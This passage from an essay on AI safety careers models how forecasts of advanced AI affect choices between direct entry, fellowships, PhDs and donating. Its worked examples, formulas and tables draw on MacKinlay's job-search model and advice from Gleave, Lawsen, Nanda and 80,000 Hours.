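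Ord's examples come from his own career. In 2009 he and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities. More than 10,000 people have joined, and Ord estimates that together they have had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. He also nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his book about the risks to humanity's survival, because he feared AGI was too close. Both projects had time to succeed, but people looking back on their best work tend to pick successes, and someone choosing a project can't know in advance whether it will succeed. Todd also thinks people can get roughly ten times as much influence by investing in career capital or building an organisation or movement, which can easily make up for the chance of being too late. Neither he nor Ord gives evidence that an ordinary degree multiplies impact by ten.

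Ord would rather the field as a whole covered the plausible dates while each person specialises in some of them. He thinks people who can achieve something now should carry on, and those with a rare chance to build an institution or rise to a position of influence shouldn't give it up because AI might come first. He also warns against choosing a plan to avoid regret. If AI made someone's project obsolete, they would feel foolish, but their decision could still have been right given what they knew.

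Levin is less opposed to this than his example suggests. He thinks the field's current division of effort may not be far from the one his weights imply, so even on his figures, some people should be preparing for later dates.

### When impact comes in a few windows

The weighted formula still assumes that each year contributes a predictable amount. In policy work, most of a person's impact may come in a few short periods when governments are suddenly willing to act. When the pandemic began in early 2020, for example, some of the people who mattered most had spent years writing plans that officials now needed. Others had no special preparation but were in the right place and reacted quickly.

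If nobody can predict these windows, the smooth curve still gives the right expected total. For example, a window that has a 25% chance of opening each year and is worth four units to someone who is ready contributes an average of one unit a year. But the curve doesn't show how much depends on luck, and it can mislead if windows are more likely in some years than in others.

Two invented cases for the ten years from 2027 to 2036 show why timing matters. Both have an average of 2.5 windows, with at most one a year. The degree takes the first two years and makes a person 40% more effective in each later window. For simplicity, both cases leave out the chance that AI cuts either career short.

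| | Start at once | Degree first |
|---|---|---|
| **25% chance every year** | | |
| Average impact | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Chance of no window while working | 6% | 10% |
| **50% chance in 2027 and 2028, about 19% in each later year** | | |
| Average impact | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Chance of no window while working | 5% | 19% |

Getting the degree is the better choice if policy windows are spread evenly over the years, but the worse one if they are more likely at the start. Someone entering policy therefore needs to estimate when governments will be most open to new ideas, which may not be when AI reaches a technical milestone.

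Readiness may also matter more than the curve indicates. A slightly less productive researcher still produces nearly as much as a colleague, but an adviser whom officials don't know, or who can't answer their question in time, may have no effect at all. A degree could help by supplying contacts and credibility, or hurt by keeping someone away from the people making decisions. Many AI policy problems are so new and narrow that a focused person can read almost everything written about one in a few months, which makes it more plausible that a newcomer could be ready early.

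Students don't have to miss every window, either. Levin is on a four-year leave from his master's and doubts he will go back. If a student in the invented example could interrupt the degree, or help while at university half as effectively as someone in a job, the average impact of the degree plan would rise from 2.8 to 3.05 when windows are evenly spread, and from 2.1 to 2.6 when they come early. In the second case, the degree plan would then be slightly better than starting at once.

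## Allowing for the chance of not getting a post

All these estimates assume the entrant gets a post. Someone who might not get one has to multiply the job's expected output by the chance of getting it, subtract something for the time spent looking, and add any useful work they would do if the search failed.

```
expected output = H × D × output in a post  +  (1 − H) × output without one

H = chance of getting a post
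D = share of that output left after the delay of searching
```

The hypothetical engineer who started work in January 2027 could expect 4.9 productive years by the end of 2034. If the engineer has only a 30% chance of getting a post, and would do no useful work without one, that falls to 1.5 years. A six-month search for a post matters much less. With a constant hazard rate and a median of seven years, it removes about 5% of the remaining output, which leaves 1.4 productive years.

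The chance of a post also affects whether training is worth the time. A course that raises this chance from 20% to 40% doubles expected output, even if the graduate works no better than before. But someone who skips the course can apply again every year. If their chance were an independent 20% each year, they would have a 67% chance of finding a post within five years. Whether the yearly chances are independent depends on why the earlier applications failed.

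### A six-month search without pay

*Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* (Dan MacKinlay, 2025) treats a career change as a gamble. Its example is Alice, a senior software engineer in her mid-thirties who gives about 10% of her income to effective charities. She has saved enough to spend six months looking for an AI safety job. Suitable openings appear at random, and each application has the same chance of success. If she has no offer after six months, she stops searching and returns to her old job.

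```
c = cost of searching, per year
n = number of suitable openings per year
p = chance that an application leads to an offer
g = yearly gain from the new job over the old one
r = discount rate per year
```

The gain combines salary, donations and the good that the work does, all in dollars. A gain of g every year, discounted at rate r, is worth g/r today. A searcher can expect n × p offers per year, so searching is worthwhile if:

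```
n × p × g / r  >  c

break-even chance per application = (c × r) / (n × g)
```

The result does not depend on the length of the runway. Every week of searching has the same expected gain or loss, so a longer runway only makes the total expected gain or loss larger.

Suppose that searching costs Alice $50,000 a year, including the donations she stops making, that 24 suitable openings appear each year, and that her discount rate is one third. These inputs reproduce MacKinlay's figure of about $690 for c × r / n, the minimum expected yearly gain that makes an application worthwhile. If the new job pays $60,000 less, ends her $18,000 of yearly donations and does good that she values at $100,000 a year, she gains $22,000 a year. She then breaks even if 3.2% of applications lead to an offer, which gives her a 32% chance of finding a post within six months. Searching is therefore worthwhile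 at any higher rate, even if she will probably not find a post in that time.

The result is very sensitive to the value Alice puts on the work. If she lowers it from $100,000 to $90,000, the break-even chance rises to 5.8%. If she lowers it to $78,000, the gain disappears, so no chance of success is high enough to break even. The model also assumes she can return to her old job at once, which makes her losses from failure look small. If it took her another three months to find work, at the same cost, she would need a chance of about 4.3% per application.

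Alice can lower the break-even chance by reducing the cost of her search. MacKinlay suggests looking for inexpensive evidence first, for instance by applying for a few posts before resigning. He also recommends applying for a career transition grant. A grant covering half the cost of the search would halve the break-even chance, while a refusal would give her reason to lower her estimate of her prospects.

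### How timelines change the break-even chance

MacKinlay notes that someone with short timelines might use a high discount rate. A simple choice is one divided by the number of years the entrant expects to have. The break-even chance is proportional to the rate, so it quadruples if the entrant expects five years instead of 20. The table uses this rate with Alice's other figures.

| Horizon | Discount rate | Break-even chance per application | Chance of a post within six months at that rate |
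|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 5% | 0.5% | 6% |
| 10 years | 10% | 0.9% | 11% |
| 5 years | 20% | 1.9% | 20% |
| 3 years | 33% | 3.2% | 32% |
| 1 year | 100% | 9.5% | 68% |

A search that fails 94% of the time can still break even if Alice has 20 years ahead of her, because the benefits of a success last so long. With one year ahead, she should search only if she will probably succeed.

The horizon is the average time until the end point, not the median. With a constant hazard rate, the median is about 69% of the average, so a median of seven years corresponds to a horizon of about ten years. A three-year horizon implies a median of about two years, much shorter than Kokotajlo's or Greenblatt's median in early 2026.

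If work done soon matters more, that can more than cancel the effect of a short horizon. Suppose Alice's horizon is five years, but she thinks work done soon matters three times as much. The good her work does rises from $100,000 to $300,000 a year, while her pay cut and lost donations stay at $78,000. Her yearly gain is then $222,000 instead of $22,000, and the break-even chance falls from 1.9% to 0.2%. So an entrant who raises the discount rate because AI may arrive soon also has to decide whether early arrival makes the work more valuable.

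### What a run of rejections means

The formula assumes that the outcome of each application is independent of the others. MacKinlay warns that this is probably too optimistic. Safety jobs are often alike, so an engineer whose skills don't suit one may not suit the next.

Suppose that a quarter of people like Alice have a 12% chance of an offer from each application and the rest have no chance. The average is 3%, and Alice doesn't know which group she is in. If everyone had a 3% chance, 31% would get at least one offer from 12 applications. With the two groups, only 20% would, because about the same number of offers would go to fewer people.

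Each rejection also makes it less likely that she belongs to the stronger group. After 12 rejections, that probability has fallen from 25% to 7%. If her horizon is five years, continuing to search is worthwhile only if each application has at least a 1.9% chance of success, and her estimate drops below that after five rejections. She should then stop, even if she has months of savings left. But in the original model, anyone who is right to start searching is right to continue until the money runs out.

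Applying while employed therefore has a benefit beyond the salary. Alice would give up little to collect those five answers, and she could resign only if some were encouraging.

### What an acceptance rate leaves out

The chance of getting a post is the hardest input to estimate. Fellowships and courses give some idea of how competitive the field is. Of the people who applied to ARENA's mid-2026 course, 4.6% finished it. The acceptance rate may have been slightly higher, since some people may have declined a place or dropped out. For jobs, a commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next* welcomed the fact that organisations could hire the top 1% of candidates, but this is an impression, not a count.

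A rate like ARENA's is an average over the whole pool, and an individual's chance can be far from it. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 50 places, and 100 strong applicants take 30 of them. The overall rate is 5%, but the strong applicants each have a 30% chance and the other 900 have about 2%. Many of ARENA's finishers had doctoral training or safety experience, so a beginner with neither should probably expect a chance below 4.6%.

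Acceptance rates also count applications rather than people, so an entrant can't tell from them how many people eventually find a place. Suppose that 100 people each apply to 20 programmes, and every programme accepts 5% of its applicants, making 100 offers in total. Each person might get one offer, or 20 people might get five each while the other 80 get none.

A low acceptance rate also doesn't show how many applicants were serious. Sending another application takes little effort, especially with AI to help write it, so the rate can fall without the competition getting any stronger. An entrant's progress through selection processes is more informative. Someone who repeatedly reaches the final interview has a better chance than the overall rate implies, and someone who never passes the first stage probably has a worse one.

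Organisations could make the search less wasteful. The same commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next* proposed that they recruit jointly, keep lists of candidates who have already qualified, and offer short, low-commitment trials. Joint recruitment would let one application count for several posts, and a trial would give both sides better evidence than an application form.

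### How much a new hire adds

If Alice gets a post that someone else would have filled, her counterfactual impact on the field is the difference between her work and the work that person would have done. This can be much smaller than her output.

MacKinlay extends his model to a whole field with a fixed number of posts each year. Employers can see exactly how good every applicant is and always choose the best. Applicants know how talent varies across the field, but not where they stand. A new applicant who gets in takes the place of the weakest person who would otherwise have got a post.

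How much a newcomer adds depends on how common exceptional candidates are. MacKinlay uses an exponential distribution for a field where candidates differ but the best are not dramatically better than the rest. In that distribution, people who exceed a standard do so by the same average margin however high it is, and that margin equals the average applicant's output. For a field with a few extraordinary candidates, he uses a Fréchet distribution, in which this average margin grows with the standard. The table shows both cases for 24 posts, in multiples of the average applicant's output. The Fréchet columns use a shape parameter of 2, which makes a successful applicant twice as productive, on average, as the person they displace.

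| Applicants for 24 posts | Chance of a post | Exponential: hire's output | Exponential: what the hire adds | Fréchet: hire's output | Fréchet: what the hire adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 10% | 3.3 | 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 2,400 | 1% | 5.6 | 1 | 11.2 | 5.6 |
| 24,000 | 0.1% | 7.9 | 1 | 35 | 18 |

In the exponential case with 2,400 applicants, a hire who counted all of their output as impact would overstate what they added by a factor of 5.6, because competition raises the standard of both the people hired and those who would otherwise have been hired in their place.

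The table also shows when many failed searches are worthwhile. Suppose that the average applicant would do work worth $100,000 a year, that a post lasts three years, and that each failed search costs charities $9,000, which is half a year of Alice's donations. With 240 applicants, one more search is worth $30,000 to the public in the exponential case and $54,000 in the Fréchet case, so it is worthwhile in both. With 2,400 applicants, it is still worth $16,800 in the Fréchet case but only $3,000 in the exponential case, which is less than the lost donations. If 99% of searches in a field fail, they might therefore be a waste of people's time, or they might produce a few researchers whose work justifies the cost of all the failures. MacKinlay says that nobody knows which is true of AI safety.

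He also argues that if exceptional candidates exist, far too many people will search. In his example, the best number of applicants is around 11,600, but people keep entering until there are more than 178,000. He explains the gap by comparing Alice's $690 cost for another application with the $18,000 the public loses while she is out of work. But this compares the cost of a single application with a whole year's donations. A six-month search would cost Alice $25,000 on the figures used here, and the public $9,000.

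This comparison suggests the opposite. In the Fréchet case with 2,400 applicants, one more search is worthwhile for the public. For Alice, after her pay cut and lost donations, it is worth about $14,500, less than the $25,000 it would cost her. If she judged her counterfactual impact correctly, she would stay in her job even though the field would gain from her trying. Too many people may still search, but a more likely reason is that they mistake their output for their impact or overrate their chances.

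How much a hire adds depends on several of the model's assumptions. Real employers make mistakes, so a larger pool improves their choices by less than the table suggests. The person who loses out may find another safety post, and the field would then keep some of their work. The number of posts also isn't always fixed. An organisation with money to spare and too few suitable candidates might create a post for a good applicant, who would then displace nobody. A founder can create posts for others as well, and MacKinlay says his model doesn't fit founders.

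Replaceability also varies within the field. Prometheus wrote in *Prometheus's Shortform* about spending a year regretting not having entered AI safety sooner, and admitted to seeing newcomers partly as more competition. A reply agreed that the field had become more mainstream, but pointed out that particular questions could still seem extremely neglected. If a new researcher can work on one of these questions, nearly all of their output may add to what the field would otherwise produce, because without them the work might not happen for years.

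### Donating the cost of the search

Alice could stay in her job and give safety organisations the money that the search would cost. On the figures above, this is $25,000, including the $9,000 she would have donated anyway. The organisations receive the money whether or not she would have found a post.

| Chance of a post | Value to the public of searching, exponential case | Value to the public of searching, Fréchet case | Value of donating |
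|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $30,000 | $54,000 | $25,000 |
| 1% | $3,000 | $16,800 | $25,000 |

If the chance of a post is 1%, donating is better whether or not exceptional candidates exist. At 10%, searching is clearly better if they exist. If they don't, searching and donating are about equal, because Alice would also stop donating once she started the new job, which reduces the $30,000 to a little under $25,000. MacKinlay concludes that someone in her position should donate unless she has strong, specific evidence that a few candidates are vastly better than the others and that she is probably one of them.

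The comparison depends on how many dollars of donations a year of work is worth. An organisation that has plenty of money but can't find the right person would gain little from another $25,000, but one with good applicants it can't afford to hire would gain a lot. Alice could ask organisations that interest her how large a donation they would accept in place of their preferred candidate, which would give her a better figure than the invented $100,000.

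The choice is also harder when someone would donate to one cause but work on another. One reader of MacKinlay's post donated only to animal welfare, which they considered the most important issue, but doubted they had the skills to work on it directly and thought AI safety work might suit them better. If this reader left a well-paid job to work on AI safety, animal welfare would lose donations. MacKinlay replied that he had avoided this problem by converting everything into dollars, and that people would value the two causes differently.

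Some people prefer to search even when they think donating might do more good. In *From Comfort Zone to Frontiers of Impact*, an experienced operations worker described his long attempt to move into higher-impact work. A commenter argued that he would achieve more by staying in his old career and donating than by searching for years while his chance of success fell with age. The jobseeker agreed that he might, but he was partly burned out in his job and wanted to be personally involved. Those are reasonable grounds for changing career, and the formula can include them in the yearly gain, provided the searcher doesn't count them as impact.

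Most students have much less to lose from a failed search than Alice, because they have no salary to give up, make no donations and can live cheaply. If searching costs $10,000 a year instead of $50,000, all else equal, the break-even chance falls to a fifth of Alice's. MacKinlay accepts that his warning applies mainly to people in mid-career. A student mainly gives up time that could have gone into training, so it matters more to compare the search with a fellowship or a degree than with a donation.

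## Comparing direct entry, fellowships, degrees and other roles

Someone whose job applications fail this year can still enter the field through a fellowship, a degree or a job that uses skills they already have. The table roughly compares these routes.

| Route | Length | Useful output along the way | Posts it leads to | Cost of leaving early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct entry | None, apart from the search | Grows within months | Research engineer or other contributor, sometimes research lead later | Small, since other employers value the experience |
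| Fellowship | 10 weeks to 4 months, plus any extension | Often one paper | Safety organisations and AI companies | The unfinished paper and perhaps the mentor's reference |
| Master's | Usually one or two years | A thesis at most | PhD programmes, policy posts | Fees, and no degree |
| PhD | Three to seven years | Close to a junior researcher's once any classes end | Research lead, professor, some government posts | Perhaps the adviser's goodwill |
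| Role using existing skills | A couple of months of preparation | Close to full output early on | Operations, communications, policy, security | Small |

### Direct entry

An engineer can check whether direct entry is realistic before giving anything up. 80,000 Hours reports two tests that employers have suggested. Google DeepMind's safety team was probably interested in interviewing people who could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic wanted to interview anyone who could, in a few weeks, add a complex feature to a major machine-learning library or fix a serious bug in one. For theorists, a decent sign of fit is that they could have got into a top-ten PhD programme in maths or theoretical computer science if they had tried.

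Much of this advice dates from 2023, when AI could do far less of the coding. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested repaired computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, so reproducing a paper with an agent's help now proves less about the person. A better test would be to pick a paper with a doubtful result and work out whether it holds.

Direct entrants can become research leads, and at some large companies the roles of running experiments and proposing them are becoming less distinct. But Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher, thinks most direct entrants won't become leads. Company leaders often set the research agenda, so engineers get little practice at choosing projects. He recommends a year or two of engineering to some people who plan to do a PhD later, because they will learn to build things faster in a company. They will take a large pay cut when they start the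 PhD, so he advises them to keep to a strict budget while their salary is high.

### Fellowships

MATS planned a ten-week programme for autumn 2026, with a stipend of $5,000 a month plus $8,000 a month for computing. Applying took one or two hours. Anthropic's four-month programme pays $3,850 a week in the United States, according to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*.

With a median of seven years until advanced AI, a four-month delay reduces a person's expected output by about 3%, so a fellowship has to improve their prospects only slightly to be worth the time. What they do after the fellowship matters more. MATS found that about five months after its 2024 extension, a third of participants were doing independent research. Gleave considers this a poor way to learn to lead research, because people working alone get little feedback. He thinks most people need at least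 an hour with a mentor every other week. About 10% of alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups, according to MATS.

### A master's degree

80,000 Hours suggests a master's as one way to get research experience before a PhD, but warns that most machine learning courses prepare students for industry. An entrant who wants to do research should therefore look for a research master's. 80,000 Hours considers an internship in a university research group even better. It also says that many people need a year or two as a research assistant to get the publications and references that a good PhD programme expects.

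A research assistant earns a salary and can often publish, while a student on a master's course usually pays fees and may produce only a thesis. The degree makes more sense in policy, the field Levin's example comes from, because employers there may care more about the credential. Someone who leaves halfway through has no degree to show an employer, but the university may keep their place open, as Levin's did for four years.

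### Roles that use existing skills

People who already have a career may not need to retrain. Benjamin Todd told Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours in May 2026 that many organisations name operations staff as a main shortage. Operations includes management, hiring, accounting and finding offices. He also described large gaps in communications and policy. He thinks people with no background in AI can move into such roles in a couple of months.

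In one of his examples, METR had about 30 potentially valuable projects but enough staff for only one or two a quarter. At that rate the projects would take roughly four to seven and a half years, and Greenblatt's median estimate of the time until AI research is fully automated was five years. Someone who helped METR hire and manage more researchers might therefore achieve more than one extra researcher would.

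An applicant may not get a job even when organisations are short of staff. Todd suggests asking people at an organisation what to do in the next three months to become the best candidate for a role, then producing some work to show them. Fellowships have begun to admit people from other careers. MATS added a track for founders and people who build up the field, and it welcomes policy professionals who write well and know how government works. Anthropic's January 2027 programme has tracks in security and in economics and policy, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026).

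### The case for a PhD

Gleave argues that a PhD is usually the best training for a research lead, because people learn which ideas are worth pursuing mainly from a good researcher's feedback on their own. Testing an idea can take six months, but an experienced mentor can often see at once whether it is promising. A student who proposes an idea every week therefore gets feedback dozens of times a year instead of twice. Students can also learn to predict what postdocs and other professors would think, and eventually find where they disagree with all of them.

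He estimates that becoming a research lead takes about five years. He doesn't recommend a PhD to people who want to run experiments, because they will learn faster on a strong engineering team. He also doesn't recommend one to most people in management and communications. Even for a future lead, he thinks an engineering job at a top safety nonprofit is probably better than a PhD in a low-ranked department where nobody works on safety.

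Gleave thought a PhD looked unattractive if transformative AI was likely within five years but much better if it was likely within ten, because the graduate would have about five years left to lead research. One reader objected that AI expected within ten years might arrive in one. Another replied that the research doesn't have to be useful in every scenario, and that if a PhD tripled the quality of someone's research, it could be worth having half as much time to do it. Tripling the quality is enough to justify the PhD if the median time until AI arrives is five years. If the median is three, it falls just short unless the student does useful work before graduating.

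Lawsen thinks PhD students often do valuable research during their degrees. In *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, he says a PhD is more like an entry-level research job than extra years of school, though he notes that American students may spend the first year or two in classes. His examples are Alex Turner's doctoral thesis and a paper by Collin Burns, who was in the second year of his PhD. They show that students can do valuable alignment research, but two examples chosen for their quality are weak evidence about the average student.

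Bilal Chughtai makes a more modest case in *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, which he wrote in late 2024 for junior researchers without firm plans, especially those who had just finished a fellowship. He recommends that even people who are unsure about a PhD apply. Applying takes a few days to a few weeks and costs about $80 per university, and applicants have until the following September to decide. A PhD gives someone who would otherwise do independent research an adviser, colleagues, computing resources and several years of stable funding. Chughtai had applied the year before while unsure, received a few good offers and became keener on a PhD over the year.

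### Objections and replies

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* argues the opposite. It is by someone who left a PhD in technical AI safety in Germany and is less confident that the advice applies elsewhere.

The former student disputes that a PhD provides fast feedback, because projects take months or years and a supervisor may offer one meeting a week and may not be an expert on the student's topic. Gleave agrees that mentorship varies a great deal, but points out that students also learn from colleagues, classes and peer review. Both would therefore advise choosing the better mentor, wherever that person works. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the internal workings of AI models, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that famous professors are often the worst supervisors because they have no time. He recommends privately asking a professor's students about their supervision, and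 turning down the place if they say bad things.

Another objection is that most academic papers change nothing. Researchers inside a company hear which safety problems are urgent and can apply their solutions, while academics may spend years on a problem that nobody there has. Gleave partly agrees. He says a PhD teaches students to predict whether an experiment will work but does little to teach them whether the result matters for safety. He recommends visiting safety organisations, attending their workshops and taking internships, which reduces the problem for students who live near such places and can get in. The objection is also weaker for fundamental research, which nobody expects companies to adopt immediately.

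The former student argues that machine learning doesn't require a doctorate either, because employers care about the quality of someone's work. The heads of the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have no graduate degrees. But one of them, Nanda, says he owes his rise mostly to luck and to joining interpretability when the field was tiny. People entering the larger field now may find it harder to do the same. 80,000 Hours says the vast majority of research leads have a PhD, and Chughtai points out that government agencies care much more about credentials than small start-ups do.

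Both sides also accept that PhDs can harm students' mental health. The former student describes working alone on hard problems, waiting months for any encouragement and having papers rejected for stupid reasons. Gleave replies that independent researchers and staff at some alignment nonprofits may fare as badly, while structured jobs are often easier. A thesis or a short research job can give an entrant some idea of how they would cope with a PhD, although enjoying a six-month project with one supervisor is weak evidence that they would enjoy five years with another.

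A new researcher may add more to the field by taking a PhD place than by taking a job, and *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* counts this as a good reason to do one. If the researcher turns down a job, the safety organisation will usually hire someone else who cares about safety, but a university might give the PhD place to someone with no interest in safety.

### Computing power and access to models

Lawsen warned in 2023 that academics would find it harder than people in industry to work on the most advanced models. The former student in Germany had this problem and regularly dropped ideas that seemed to need too much computing power. In *Should You Apply for a PhD in AI (2025-26)?*, Bhalgat adds that a new kind of model can make a thesis topic irrelevant halfway through the PhD. He recommends topics that are likely to stay relevant, including evaluation and safety.

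A reply under *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* calls academics' access to computing power "a medium-sized deal". Academics can often show that a method works on a small model, but someone with a larger budget then has to test it on a big one. Limited computing power is less of a problem for work on benchmarks, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and interpretability. Small training runs on existing models can also be affordable.

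Fellows in Anthropic's program mainly use openly available models and public interfaces that any customer can pay for, according to the University of Chicago page. So Anthropic thinks that much of the research it wants can be done without a company's own systems. However, Anthropic says each fellow gets about $15,000 a month for computing, which would come to $180,000 over a full year. Many doctoral students would struggle to get that much, so a student considering a department may want to ask how much they could spend on computing there.

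Outside funding cannot buy access to an unreleased model or to internal data, such as the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report. Someone whose research depends on either should prefer a job at an AI company, or a PhD that includes an agreed collaboration with one.

### Correcting for work done during training

The basic break-even multiplier treats training as a pure delay. If R is that multiplier, and a student produces a fraction f of what they would have produced by entering directly, the requirement becomes:

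```
required multiplier = R − f × (R − 1)
```

With a median of five years and a five-year course, R is 2. A direct entrant with steady output can then expect to produce half of their total output during those five years and half afterwards. A student who is half as productive during the course falls behind by a quarter of the direct entrant's expected total. To catch up, the student has to produce 1.5 times as much as the direct entrant after the course.

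| Median years to the end point | f = 0 | f = 0.25 | f = 0.5 | f = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

Under Kokotajlo's forecast, setting f to 0.5 in the formula lowers the multiplier for a five-year course from 1.7 to about 1.35 if the benefit lasts until 2060, and from 3.1 to about 2 if it ends after 2036.

Much of the disagreement about PhDs is over the value of f. If student papers usually have little impact, as *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* suggests, f is close to zero. 80,000 Hours thinks that with a good mentor and topic, a student's work could be at least as good as their early work elsewhere. That would make f at least 1, so the degree would not have to raise later output, whatever the forecast. Most students probably fall between these extremes. A student who spends two years in classes, or on topics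 unrelated to safety, should use a low f.

The comparison has to use what the person would have done in those years. If they would also have spent the first year or two of a job learning, the student's share is larger than a comparison with an experienced researcher implies. But someone who has already lowered the multiplier because a graduate skips that slow start should not also apply the full correction, since that would count part of the same effect twice.

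### Four entrants

The examples below use a constant hazard rate with a median of seven years and measure output in productive years. The chances and outputs are invented. Someone who fails to get a post receives no credit for later work. Unless stated otherwise, a new hire produces 0.4 productive years in the first year, 0.9 in the second and 1 in each later year, which gives an expected total of 9.0.

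The final-year undergraduate has an offer of a five-year PhD on a safety topic, and a 30% chance of getting a post if they apply now. In the five years of the PhD, they would contribute 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 productive years respectively. After graduating, they would have a 60% chance of getting a post, and would contribute 1.5 productive years for each year they worked in it.

The recent machine-learning graduate has an offer of a four-month fellowship, which would yield 0.1 productive years and a 60% chance of a post afterwards. Applying for posts immediately would give them a 35% chance of getting one.

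The 35-year-old security engineer has a 40% chance of getting a security post at a safety organisation. Their existing skills would let them contribute 0.6 productive years in the first year and 1 in each year after that. If they took a two-year master's instead, they would produce nothing useful during it and then have a 30% chance of getting a research post. A civil servant of the same age has the same prospects in research but an 80% chance of moving to AI policy work within government, where they would be as productive as the engineer would be in the security post.

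| Entrant | Expected productive years | What would reverse the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate | PhD 6.4, applying for posts 2.7 | A chance of a post above 72% now, or below 17% after the PhD |
| Machine-learning graduate | Fellowship 5.3, applying for posts 3.1 | A firm job offer that cannot wait |
| Security engineer | Security 3.7, retraining 2.2 | A year of research worth more than 1.7 years of security work, or a chance of a security post below 24% |
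| Civil servant | Policy 7.4, retraining 2.2 | A year of research worth more than 3.3 years of policy work |

The undergraduate's result depends little on the forecast. If the median is three years, the PhD still leads direct entry by 1.8 productive years to 1.0. If the median stays at seven years but work in the first two years is worth three times as much, the PhD leads by 6.8 to 3.4. The PhD gives the student five years of useful work and doubles their chance of a post, while most attempts at direct entry fail.

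If the undergraduate receives a job offer, however, the job is worth 9.0 expected productive years, so the PhD is better only if it has more than an 89% chance of leading to a post. If a post were certain in both cases, the PhD would have to raise later output by 34% to break even. With a median timeline of three years, the PhD would have to more than double later output. Timelines therefore matter much more to someone who can already get a job.

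The fellowship would break even for the graduate even if it barely improved their chance of a post, because the 0.1 productive years roughly make up for the delay. The assumed 60% is close to the share of participants in MATS's 2024 extension who later worked on safety full-time. The 35% is a guess, since nobody has measured what such people would have achieved without a fellowship. Even if the fellowship guaranteed a post afterwards, a firm job offer would be worth more unless the fellowship also raised later output by about 2%. The graduate could avoid the choice by asking the employer for a later start date.

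For the engineer, the result depends on the chance of getting a post and the relative value of the work. If the two routes had the same chance of success, research would have to be only 1.25 times as valuable as security work. Retirement at 65 hardly affects the calculation, because this forecast gives only a 5% chance that AI takes more than 30 years to arrive.

The example probably understates the case for a senior civil servant to stay in policy. Todd stressed in the interview with Qureshi that a new graduate and a senior official have very different leverage. An official who already advises ministers might achieve several times as much as a new hire and would give up that position by retraining.

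### Deciding in stages

If the undergraduate applies for the PhD and jobs at the same time and takes a job if one comes, their expected output is 7.2 productive years. If they first spend a year applying for jobs and start the PhD only if that fails, it is 6.8. Either plan is better than accepting the PhD without looking for a job. Lawsen also thought it was a mistake to start a PhD before checking whether one could go straight into work, at least in careers that don't require the degree.

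Applying early is important because many PhD programmes have December deadlines for a start the following September, and letters of recommendation are often the hardest part to arrange at short notice. Someone can apply in December, start a fellowship in January and still decide in September whether to take up a PhD place. The fellowship comes too late to help with that application, but waiting for its results before applying would delay the PhD by a year and reduce expected output by about 9%, assuming a median of seven years. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* advises applicants to tell a prospective adviser that they may not start.

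Students can also leave a PhD early. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that people often wrongly assume they must finish. The degree is a place to learn, so a student who gets a better research job has already got what the degree is for. He had recently persuaded Josh Engels to leave an interpretability PhD a few years early and join his team. Nanda benefits from such decisions and admits he is biased, but his hiring of Engels shows that a student can get a research job without finishing the degree.

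A review date can add a good deal to the expected value of a PhD. Suppose the undergraduate applies for posts at the end of the second year of the PhD, with a 40% chance of getting one, and would be fully productive in that post. Taking the job would then yield 9.6 expected productive years and staying would yield 7.6, so they should leave if offered one. This one review raises the value of starting the PhD from 6.4 to 7.1 expected productive years. If the student had at least a 78% chance of a post after graduating, they should turn the job down and finish the PhD.

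Before starting, the former PhD student in Germany decided to reassess later and leave if the PhD was no longer right. When the time came, the student was unhappy and unproductive and had stopped believing in the work's impact. The earlier commitment made it easier to quit, which can feel like failing or letting people down. Nanda recommends a serious review at least every six months, including some real applications. A student could write down in advance what would change the decision to stay, such as a job offer, a supervisor who stops helping, or a three-year change in the median forecast.

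Leaving a PhD has drawbacks that the example omits. It may upset an adviser whose references the student still needs. Chughtai warns that it could harm the wider safety community, presumably because professors who lose students this way may hesitate to accept similar applicants. A foreign student may lose the right to stay in the country. Nanda says it is often quite easy to take a year's leave, which lets a student try a job without giving up the PhD place. An engineer or civil servant can ask an employer for unpaid leave to do a fellowship, and resign only if the fellowship leads to a job.

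The option to leave a PhD early does not protect a student if advanced AI arrives with little warning. A second-year review of whether to stay comes too late if AI automates research in the first year, and a student who leaves after alarming news may be competing for jobs with many others who read the same news. Someone who would start a PhD only because they could leave quickly should find out which employers would consider them now.

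## How 80,000 Hours changed its advice from 2024 to 2026

80,000 Hours gives free career advice to people who want to work on the world's most pressing problems. It is named after the number of hours in an average career, about 40 years of full-time work. It now concentrates on catastrophic risks from advanced AI (80,000 Hours, 2026). It runs a website, a podcast, a video programme, an advice service and a job board, mainly for people aged 18 to 45. It has 50 staff, according to *80,000 Hours is hiring a lot right now* (Koehler, 2026).

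80,000 Hours changed its top-ranked career path in 2024 and narrowed its work to AGI in 2025. In early 2026, it pushed back its headline date for AGI. Its written advice on PhDs in AI safety stayed the same.

### Career capital and PhDs before 2025

80,000 Hours published a review of machine learning PhDs in June 2017. On a podcast episode it released in November 2018, two machine learning engineers discussed faster ways into alignment. *Career review* (Hilton, 2023), released that December, is an audio reading of 80,000 Hours' later guide to technical safety research.

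In the guide, 80,000 Hours told readers that they would probably need some career capital before getting an empirical research job. Career capital means the skills, credentials, connections and savings that increase a person's later impact. The usual way to build it was to become a very good software engineer at a large technology company or a promising start-up. The leading AI companies were probably the best places to learn machine learning engineering, although working there might do harm by speeding up AI.

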